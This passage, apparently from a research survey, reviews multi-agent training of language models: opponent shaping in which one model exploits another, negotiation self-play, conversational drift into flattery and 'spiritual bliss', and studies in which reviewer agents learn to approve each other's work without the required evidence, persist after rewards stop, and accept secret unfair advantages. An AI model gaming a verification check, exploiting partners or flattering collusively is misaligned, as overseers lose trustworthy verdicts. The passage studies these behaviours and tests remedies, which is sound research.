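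Advantage Alignment avoids unravelling for a different reason. Its added term depends on advantages from earlier rounds, so it does not weaken as the end approaches. If all of Alice's earlier advantages were +1, S_t would be 1.7 in round three and 5.5 in round ten, and the update would favour a kind move most strongly in the last round, when a selfish player has no reason to be kind. Two agents trained this way can therefore cooperate in a game of known length, even though their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

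A selfish learner facing a fixed Advantage Alignment agent should still learn to be greedy in round ten, but it gains very little by doing so. In Trust-and-Split, an agent that turns greedy only in the last round gains 2.5 points on average in a run worth about 500. The instructions in Split No-Comm also describe the game as "multiple independent rounds", so the agents may have had to learn its length from experience. These experiments are therefore a weak test of unravelling, and a game with a large prize for betrayal in an announced last round would be a stronger one.

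The rewards also arrived in every round. Piche and colleagues added up each agent's payoffs from the current round onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.96 depending on the game. With a pure end-of-run reward and no discount, that sum is the same number in every round, and so is the advantage. The formula then becomes

credit in round t = A + β(t − 1) × A × B

Suppose the run went badly for both agents, so that A and B are both −1, and β is 0.5. The credit in round five is −1 + 0.5 × 4 × 1 = +1. The credit is positive from the fourth round on, so the update would reinforce the moves made in those rounds even though the run went badly. Without another way of dividing a single final score among the rounds, Advantage Alignment therefore looks unsuitable for environments that give only such a score.

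### When only one agent shapes the other

Advantage Alignment agents learned against partners that used the same rule, whereas *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested what happens when only one agent shapes the other's learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS to language models. The naive learner updates its weights after every run of 20 rounds, while the *shaper* updates only after five such runs, using its total reward across all of them. The shaper can therefore learn to accept a loss now if this changes the other agent's later behaviour. It has no access to the other agent's weights. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred.

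Both agents were copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, and each move was a single token such as C or D. The table gives the average reward per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper and naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each, on average | 2.98 and 1.01 |
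| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating often. It then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually until it was taking nearly the maximum payoff. Agents that started out less cooperative needed encouragement for longer, but the shaper exploited them almost as completely. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of past moves without the slower update schedule, but this did not produce the effect.

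Surprisingly, the naive learner kept cooperating, even though constant defection would have earned it 1 point per round instead of 0.1. The reason may be that policy-gradient updates shrink in proportion to p(1 − p) as the probability p of an action approaches 1, because the agent rarely tries the alternative. A learner that the shaper had first taught to cooperate 99% of the time would then be very slow to stop. If so, longer training might eventually lead it to defect.

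Shaping helped both sides in Stag Hunt. Among naive pairs, 90% had learned to hunt hare, which is safer but has a lower payoff, whereas every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, all pairs cooperated. But when Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. The summed reward in Trust-and-Split had also produced cooperators that others could exploit.

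In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers exploited naive learners and reciprocated with each other, as they had when M-FOS was used with small networks. The exploitation matters most for systems that keep learning from interactions with outsiders, because an outsider could influence their weights through ordinary play. The experiments did not include free conversation, which might make shaping easier or give the victim a way to object.

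### Negotiations in which greed can lose the deal

Self-play on separate rewards does not always end in mutual greed. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players discuss how to divide books, hats and balls and then submit private claims. If the claims do not match, both players get nothing. The reward comes only at the end of the run, after both players have submitted their claims.

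Liao and colleagues changed only the final score, using the formula

reward = own points + λ × the other player's points

The players are a team when λ = 1, each plays for itself when λ = 0, and the game is zero-sum when λ = −1. In each of up to ten iterations, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself and was then trained to imitate the dialogues with above-average rewards. This gives a cruder training signal than a policy gradient because the model learns nothing directly from its bad games.

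| Final score | Average in self-play, before and after | Average with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Team (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Own points (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The highest possible averages in self-play are 15 for the team score and 7.5 for the players' own points. The rise under λ = 0 is consistent with the greedy results because the two games treat conflicting claims differently. Two agents that both claim everything still share the coins in Trust-and-Split, but in Deal or No Deal they score zero and the program discards the dialogue. A player in Deal or No Deal can therefore be selfish only within a deal that the other accepts.

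Most of the improvement also came from reaching valid agreements rather than from bargaining better. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games, because it made formatting errors and invented items. After training, it agreed in 96.4% of the games played for its own points, but only 46% of those games ended in a division where neither player could gain without the other losing, compared with 90% under the team score. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned advanced negotiation tactics. Its conversations grew shorter when it played for itself and longer when it played for the team.

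In the zero-sum version, the model got better at reaching agreements with its own copy, but not at playing GPT-4, and in early tests it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. Players have little reason to agree under this reward, because any deal that puts one player ahead puts the other behind, and the losing player could have had zero by refusing.

### Training agents to read one another

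A final score also does little to teach an agent what its partner knows or wants. *EpiAgent* (2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and University College London, adds a separate reward for learning this and tests it on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. Before each action, the model guesses the other agent's hidden negotiating or betting style. The guess earns a reward if it makes the other agent's next message more predictable, so the program never has to reveal the actual style. Training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the actions based on them.

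The model trained on buying and selling second-hand goods and on five-round matches of Kuhn poker. The reward from the game itself comes only at the end. The poker player with more chips gets 1 and the other gets −1. A seller gets 0 for a deal at the lowest price it should accept and 1 for a deal at its target price, with the reverse for a buyer. Both get 0 if they do not agree.

The researchers measured playing strength rather than cooperation, but readers can use their figures to check roughly how both sides did in the bargaining game. Each pair is two copies of the same agent.

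| Agent | Buyer | Seller | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without this training | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Trained on the final reward alone | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Trained on guesses and actions | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Ordinary self-play moved some of the gains from sellers to buyers and left the total about the same. With the training in guessing, both sides did better than under ordinary self-play. The total is only a rough measure, because each side's reward uses its own price range. Still, the improvement suggests that agents can learn to find better deals without being rewarded for generosity. The guesses contributed to the results. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the buyer's average against a fixed opponent fell from 0.16 to 0.01, and when they supplied the true style, it rose to 0.20.

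Yu and Li applied a similar idea to hidden-role games, adding separate signals for reading and influencing other players. To judge the effect on social behaviour, they had trained agents play against models without that training in games such as Avalon, where a secret minority tries to sabotage the group. This shows whether the training helps an agent win, but testing how such agents treat one another would require trained agents on both sides. Skill at reading and influencing others also helps with deception, which the saboteurs in Avalon need to win.

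### Larger models and behaviour outside the games

All the models that became greedy in these experiments were small by current standards. A larger model might propose a fair rule in its first message and remember who broke it, so training could reinforce reciprocity. But it might also be better at deception, and Leibo and colleagues found with small networks that greater capacity strengthened whichever strategy took more skill. The naive update itself would not favour fairness in a larger model.

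The evidence for Advantage Alignment is even narrower. Piche and colleagues also tried it on Olmo3 7B, an open model from another family, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Better settings might fix this. Larger groups pose a harder problem, because an agent that stops cooperating to punish one defector may also hurt everyone who cooperated.

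Another concern is that training a model to be greedy in a game might also make it selfish in other work. SPIRAL showed that training on games can improve reasoning on other tasks, but better mathematics scores are not evidence that selfishness also transfers. The payoffs in the social dilemmas don't show whether it does either, because they measure behaviour only inside the games. Piche and colleagues' greedy and cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split could be used to test this. Both started from the same Qwen model and played the same game, but the greedy agents were rewarded for their own points and the cooperative agents for the sum of all agents' points. If the greedy agents also misled customers or took credit for a colleague's work more often than the cooperative ones, the difference in reward would be the likely cause.

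## Conversations between language models: where they drift without further training

Multi-agent training starts from how a model already behaves with another model. The simplest way to observe this behaviour is to let two copies write to each other with no task. Any drift then comes from the growing transcript.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic described the first widely discussed case in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty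 messages.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training.

When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage. That stage may therefore depend on forcing both copies to keep replying after they would have stopped.

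These open-ended conversations all began similarly, so they are weak evidence that Opus 4 returns to the pattern from many starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some harmful. About 13% of these test conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open."

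### Newer models and other developers

Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that spiritual declarations were rare in 1,160 simulated test conversations with Claude Opus 4.1, with no clear change from Opus 4. But Opus 4.1 was talking to an auditor model that ran test scenarios, so the result doesn't show what two copies would do when left alone.

Anthropic returned to conversations between copies in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The most common topics included:

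| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether they were merely performing | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 counts conversations by main topic, whereas the earlier 90–100% counted any exploration of consciousness, so the two figures are consistent. *Section 7* of the same summary adds that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, rather than in bliss or strings of emoji. Newer Claude models therefore still drift, but towards other subjects. Something in their training must have changed where they drift, though we can't tell what from these figures.

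The spiritual pattern also appears in models other than Claude. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. These classifications depend on the judgment of Sonnet 4.5, which was itself one of the seven models.

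The drift can affect what a model does next, as long as the transcript stays in its context. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations before dangerous scientific requests. The share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after conversations that had ended in bliss. But the blissful conversations came mostly from different models than the others. For DeepSeek, even a conversation about arithmetic made attacks less successful. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests afterwards, so its apparent gain in safety came partly from refusing more requests in general.

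### Testing for attractors in debates

An attractor should draw in conversations that begin differently. Ko and Geiping (2026) tested this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* with 20-turn debates on 20 topics, from zoos to the death penalty. The debaters were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Alibaba. In each debate, one model received reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

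Ko and Geiping define an attractor as a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into whatever the topic. To look for one, they used a program that converts each reply into 384 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic and compared the final replies, using this score:

separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies ÷ spread of the model's own final replies

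The paper treats a score above 1 as evidence that a model has its own region, and all eight models passed, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the formula can't produce a score below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical sets of replies would score 2, and four of the models scored less than that.

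Other checks give firmer support. Repeated debates ended in similar regions, and so did discussions in which neither copy had to take a side. When Ko and Geiping grouped the final replies by model, the groups scored 0.066 on a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1. This is weak clustering, but randomly shuffled labels almost never scored as high.

However, the debates did not generally converge. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. It grew by 31% to 51% for GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron, and more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.5 in shorter, ten-turn debates. Any attractors these models have are probably habits of style that persist while the content spreads out.

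### From argument to agreement

The tone of the debates changed more clearly than their position in this space. Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate every turn. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive tone rose from 0.16 to 0.48, while rebuttals fell from 16% to 6% of what the debaters wrote. The debaters also sounded more certain, with hedging falling from 0.39 to 0.10.

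The models differed in how they reached agreement. The table compares early and late turns. All columns except agreement use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Agreement | Positive tone | Flattery | Comments on the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.36 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.61 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
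| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.07 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.15 |

All six models became more agreeable, but only three became more flattering. GPT-4o mini debated medical marijuana with a copy of itself and ended by repeatedly calling the copy's commitment "commendable". Nemotron repeated slogans with growing certainty, and Claude Haiku increasingly wrote about the conversation instead of the topic.

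When different models debated, each usually ended between its own habits and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measured this as a pull, where 0 means that a model ended where it does with a copy of itself and 1 means that it moved all the way to its partner's usual ending. Claude Haiku moved the least, with an average pull of 0.27. In a debate about banning phones in schools, it asked whether the two models had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began commenting on the conversation too.

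GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, 0.67, and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. But it debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini, so it may be malleable only with that partner.

### Why conversations drift

One explanation for the drift is that the exchange amplifies small biases, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly asking an AI to recreate its own picture. On this account, Claude's training gave it a slightly "hippie" character, and two copies reinforce it in each other.

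A slight bias in each reply could become obvious over a long conversation. Suppose each reply keeps 90% of the warmth of the previous message and adds 0.05 of its own. The warmth settles at 0.5, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5, whether the conversation starts at 0 or at 1. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.26 after seven replies and 0.48 after thirty. That would fit Anthropic's finding that conversations that ended early typically stopped short of the spiritual stage. If only one side adds warmth, the level settles at about 0.25.

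The calculation also allows for drift that levels off. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, each model's opinions settled at a characteristic level instead of becoming steadily more extreme as unlimited amplification would predict.

Another possible explanation is that the conversations drift because no human takes part. Developers train assistants to please a person who brings a task, corrects mistakes and leaves when satisfied. Without such a person, two assistants can only keep pleasing each other. Ko and Geiping mention a version of this idea, in which a model without a human partner falls back on whatever character its training reinforced most. Anthropic found a lower rate of spiritual conversations in tests with tasks or roles, which is consistent with this explanation. But those tests changed the partner, the prompt and the length of the conversation at the same time, so they can't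 isolate the effect of a task.

Conversations may also drift because the speakers are copies with the same habits, so neither is likely to resist the direction the other takes. Ko and Geiping's figures support this explanation for tone but not for agreement. With four of the six models as partners, the other models' agreement rose more over the debate than it did with copies of themselves. Positive tone usually rose less, and it rose much less when the partner was Grok or Nemotron. Models can thus talk each other into agreement without being copies, while a partner with a less positive tone seems to limit how positive the other becomes.

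These explanations are compatible. Amplification describes how a bias grows, training models as assistants could introduce the bias, and pairing copies of a model removes a possible check on it. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish could only guess at the cause.

Better experiments would vary the partner and the task separately. Researchers could pair Claude Sonnet 4.5, which drifts into bliss, with either a copy of itself or Grok 4.3, which mostly doesn't, and run each pairing with and without a task. If giving the two copies a task stopped the drift, the lack of a purpose would be the more likely cause. If the drift stopped only when Grok was the partner, the more likely cause would be the habits that the copies share.

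Researchers could test amplification directly by rewriting one message in a neutral tone halfway through a conversation. A temporary drop in warmth would show that the transcript was sustaining the warmth. Comparing a model before and after its training as an assistant would show whether that training supplies the original bias.

### How a reward could strengthen or remove the drift

The models in these conversations have fixed weights and receive no reward, so the conversations show only how models would behave at the start of multi-agent training. Their behavior at the end depends on which runs earn high scores, which these conversations don't show.

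Suppose Alice and Bob have 30 messages to write a program, and tests decide their score at the end. In 60% of runs, they drift into praising each other and leave mistakes uncorrected, so they succeed only 20% of the time. In the other runs, they succeed 70% of the time. The average score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4, so runs with the drift have an average advantage of −0.2 and the others +0.3. Training therefore makes the praise less common.

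A judge that scores friendly transcripts higher could replace the tests. If it gives 0.8 to the 60% of runs that drift and 0.6 to the others, the average is 0.72. The advantages are then +0.08 and −0.12, so training strengthens the drift. If the drift doesn't affect the score, training changes it only by chance.

A strong drift could also be hard to train away. If praise takes over in 999 of 1,000 runs, most groups of 16 runs will contain no run without it to compare against the others. Even a reward that favours staying on task would then rarely reinforce that behaviour. A developer could get around this by starting some runs with a different partner or by giving the agents a way to stop.

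## Repeated games between models with fixed weights: how collusion forms, lasts and can be trained away

Models with fixed weights can still adapt to a score if a program reports it after every run and each agent keeps a record of earlier runs. A note such as "I lost points when I rejected Bob's work" can change an agent's next decision, and deleting the record undoes the change.

### A checking rule that agents can follow only by rejecting

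Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, found that agents can learn in this way to approve each other's work without checking it. Alice and Bob play a series of ten runs. In each run:

1. Each agent does its own task with tools, such as deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
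3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. The program announces the reward and whether each verdict was right. Each agent then writes a private reflection, which stays in its memory.

An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its partner's tool calls. A log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but an agent's five messages hold only about 1,000. The complete log never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

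The reward instead depends on whether each verdict matches the actual quality of the work. Both agents receive 10 points for each match, so each can earn up to 20 per run. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights that solves 86–87% of the tasks. In about 87% of the cases where Alice rejects Bob's work, the program therefore reports that her verdict is wrong. Rejecting earns 1.3 points on average, and accepting earns 8.7.

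In the first run, the model always followed the rule. Agents gave in 30% of the time after one rejection that the program had marked as wrong, and 83% of the time after three. By the sixth run, every agent had accepted without a log, and both agents did so in 97.5% of the runs after that. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in most of the ten models they tested. In 93.6% of all series, both agents accepted without the log at least once.

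The change usually appeared first in the private reflections. In Shi and colleagues' published records, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without a log. After such a reflection, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next run 64% of the time, compared with 11% after any other reflection. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%. This doesn't prove that the reflections cause the change, because the same feedback could produce both.

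These agents collude in the sense that both gain by defeating the purpose of the check. But unlike sellers that keep prices high together, they don't need each other's help. Alice's 8.7 points for accepting do not depend on Bob's verdict, so she would gain by accepting even if Bob always rejected. The behaviour is closer to two agents gaming the same score separately, although some pairs explicitly agree to cooperate. The harm comes from accepting wrong work, and the Qwen agents accepted about 81% of it.

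The designers didn't suggest collusion or offer the agents a chance to collude, and the agents found their own reasons for relaxing the rule. But the designers rewarded the result and also set a rule that made honest verdicts unprofitable.

### Why a penalty for mistakes has to keep growing

An obvious repair is to punish agents for accepting bad work. Suppose an agent without the log earns +1 for a verdict that turns out right and −1 for one that turns out wrong, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, the expected rewards are

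accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

rejecting: (1 − p) − p

Accepting earns more whenever 2p is greater than (1 − p)(2 + λ). The penalty therefore works only if

λ > (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48 ÷ 0.13, or about 11. It rises steeply as agents improve:

| Share of work that is correct | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
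| 99% | 196 |

When bad work is rare, the penalty seldom applies, so it has to be huge to outweigh everything an agent loses by rejecting good work. A developer would need to know p and raise the penalty whenever the agents got better. Rare but enormous penalties would also make the training signal very noisy.

The formula implies that more competent agents have a stronger incentive to accept blindly, but the results for Shi and colleagues' ten models fit this only loosely. On Luo and colleagues' ten test series, the correlation between task success and collusion works out at about 0.46. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks (91.5%) and colluded in 82% of runs. But Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5% and colluded in 85%, while Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and colluded in 14%. The incentive cannot explain such a large gap, so the models probably also differ in how strictly they follow a written rule.

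The same reward should have a similar effect if training uses it to update the weights. A reviewer that accepts half the time averages 5 points per verdict. Accepting earns an average of 3.7 points more than that, and rejecting 3.7 points less, so an end-of-run reward for correct verdicts would train reviewers to skip the check. Luo and colleagues make this argument but don't report training a model on such a reward, so the size of the effect is unknown.

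### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE replaces the training reward with one that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 point, whatever the value of p. With the log, a correct verdict earns +1, so an agent that never tries to obtain evidence also misses out on reward. During training, the agents still see the old points and feedback, and only the algorithm that updates the weights uses the new reward.

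Luo and colleagues also rewarded each kind of output separately instead of using a single score. A verdict receives the reward in the table, and a message receives the average of the rewards for both agents' verdicts. A reflection receives the reward for the agent's next verdict, because that is the decision it can influence. When an agent works on its own task, it earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

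The program compares each of these steps with the same step in three other series that have the same tasks. If Alice accepts without a log in the second run of one series and rejects in the other three, the rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0. The acceptance then has an advantage of −1.73, and each rejection has an advantage of +0.58. Using one total reward per series instead could reinforce unsupported acceptances. For example, if three series contain one each and the fourth contains two, the first three score above average, and the update reinforces every step in them, including the acceptances.

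The training used 192 series of six runs, long enough for collusion to develop. In some of them, the agents could send the whole log. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten new series of ten runs, with these results under the message limit:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
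| Verdicts that accept defective work | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Rewarding an agent for its own task helped preserve its ability. After four of the twelve updates, the version trained with the full method solved 86.7% of the tasks and colluded in 8.3% of six-run tests, while a version trained without the task reward solved 80.8% and colluded in 25.0%.

Training changed how the agents responded to feedback. The program still marked 86% of the trained agents' rejections as wrong, compared with 91% before training. But the share of reflections that relaxed the rule after such feedback fell from 78% to 32%. When a trained agent did relax the rule in a reflection, it accepted without the log in the next run 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

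A trained agent usually stayed strict even when its partner was untrained. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%. After training, collusion occurred in at most 1.7% of runs even when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

When the agents could send the whole log, the trained model still accepted 92.3% of the work for which the log had arrived, about the same as before. Acceptances without a complete log fell less sharply, from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts. But in about 64% of those remaining acceptances, the reviewer had received a complete or nearly complete log that failed the program's word-for-word comparison.

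These effects are large, but they come from one training run in one game. Under the message limit, a perfectly obedient reviewer rejects everything, including the 87% of work that is correct, so a developer learns nothing about quality from its verdicts. PROVE can train agents to follow a rule, but the rule itself has to be useful. It also requires a program outside the agents' control to check whether the evidence arrived, which is practical for logs and test results but not for a review that depends on judging whether an argument is sound.

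### Stopping the reward does not stop the behaviour

A developer who discovers a colluding pair could also change the agents' circumstances instead of their weights. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested several such remedies on pairs that had already begun to collude. The agents played Shi and colleagues' game with code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. Once both agents had accepted without the log in two runs, Cahyono saved their complete record, collecting 15 records each for GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono then resumed each record several times, changing one condition each time, so every comparison began from the same history.

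The table gives the share of later runs in which both agents accepted without the log. Most continuations lasted five runs, but those with a penalty and the comparison with continued reward lasted four.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
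| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of ten runs. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion, which then continued for another five runs without it.

The unexplained penalty failed even though 10 points are enough to remove the incentive to accept work without the log. If Bob's work is correct, accepting it without the log now earns 10 − 10 = 0, the same as rejecting it. If the work is wrong, accepting earns −10 and rejecting +10. Alice therefore gains by rejecting only when the work is wrong. If 87% of it is correct, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, Bob makes no mistake in 57% of four-run continuations, so Alice has few chances to discover that rejecting is now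 better. The shortage of chances cannot explain why DeepSeek and Gemini mostly carried on after a message had named the violation.

Simple repetition doesn't explain the persistence either. Cahyono cut some records off before the first collusive run, when they were mostly rejections, and introduced a new rule that let agents rely on summaries. With each model, the agents then accepted in at least 29 of their first 30 verdicts, so they could abandon a habit of rejecting as soon as the rule changed.

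### Replacing one partner

Cahyono replaced one agent in a pair with a fresh copy by wiping its memory. With the reward stopped, the fresh copy never accepted without a log, which ended the pair's collusion. The remaining agent still accepted without a log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

While the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Cahyono counted collusion as having returned once both agents had accepted without the log in two runs. GPT-6-Luna pairs met this criterion within five runs in 15 of 30 continuations, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, whether or not one of the agents was experienced. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 continuations where the newcomer came from a different model.

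Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners lost most of their extra profit when they met unfamiliar partners, because each had adapted to one rival's responses. The language models' habit of treating a summary as sufficient evidence carried over better to new partners, because the reasons for it in their records applied to anyone's summary.

### Which memories matter

To find out where the habit was stored, Cahyono stopped the reward without notice and deleted one part of both agents' memories:

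| Part deleted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |

Deleting the reflections made little difference, even though a reflection usually comes before the first unsupported acceptance. The reflections may help start the behaviour, after which the rest of the record contains enough precedents to sustain it. Deleting only these private notes would leave most of the collusion in place.

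In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna records, Cahyono limited how many recent runs the agents could remember. With a memory of two runs, collusion stopped immediately. With a memory of five, both agents accepted in 24% of the first five runs and in none of the next five, by which time the rewarded runs had dropped out of memory. With full memory, the rate stayed at 72%. For this model, then, the unrewarded runs were not enough to sustain collusion unless the agents also remembered the earlier rewards.

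Because memory carries the pattern from one run to the next, the collusion can outlast a conversation without leaving any trace in the weights.

### Making the rule possible to follow

Removing the message limit was the most effective remedy that left the memories intact. Cahyono told the agents that they could send complete logs, and planted faults in Bob's work for three runs. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents that had learned to accept summaries still read a complete log carefully when they had one.

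The colluding agents also showed little sign of loyalty to each other. In a test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the log had arrived. The true answer lost the partner 10 points, yet colluding agents gave it all 60 times. When Bob admitted that its work might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it anyway, Alice agreed in only 2 of 27 cases. The collusion therefore looks more like a shared habit of ignoring one impractical rule than a general alliance against the developer.

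Cahyono included only pairs that had begun to collude within ten runs, so the results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, collusion continued in only 1 of 25 runs after a notice that the reward had stopped.

### When designers offer the opportunity

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, agents had to find their own way around the rule. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents an advantage shared with one other player. The offer described the advantage as secret and unfair, and agents could refuse it without penalty. The settings were Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and a text version of Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river.

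Ten of the twelve models accepted the offer at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, these two accepted the same advantages in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of advantage. An offer that raised ethical concerns reduced acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less. A refusal under one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse under another.

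Four small models then played the games. In Liar's Bar, agents that could exchange private messages with a partner scored an average of 31.8 points per game, compared with 10.3 for agents that could not. An equality index, where 1 means equal scores, fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. The designers gave agents the opportunity and the games rewarded them for using it, so these results measure whether agents will accept an advantage, not whether they would look for one.

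### When designers pay for success

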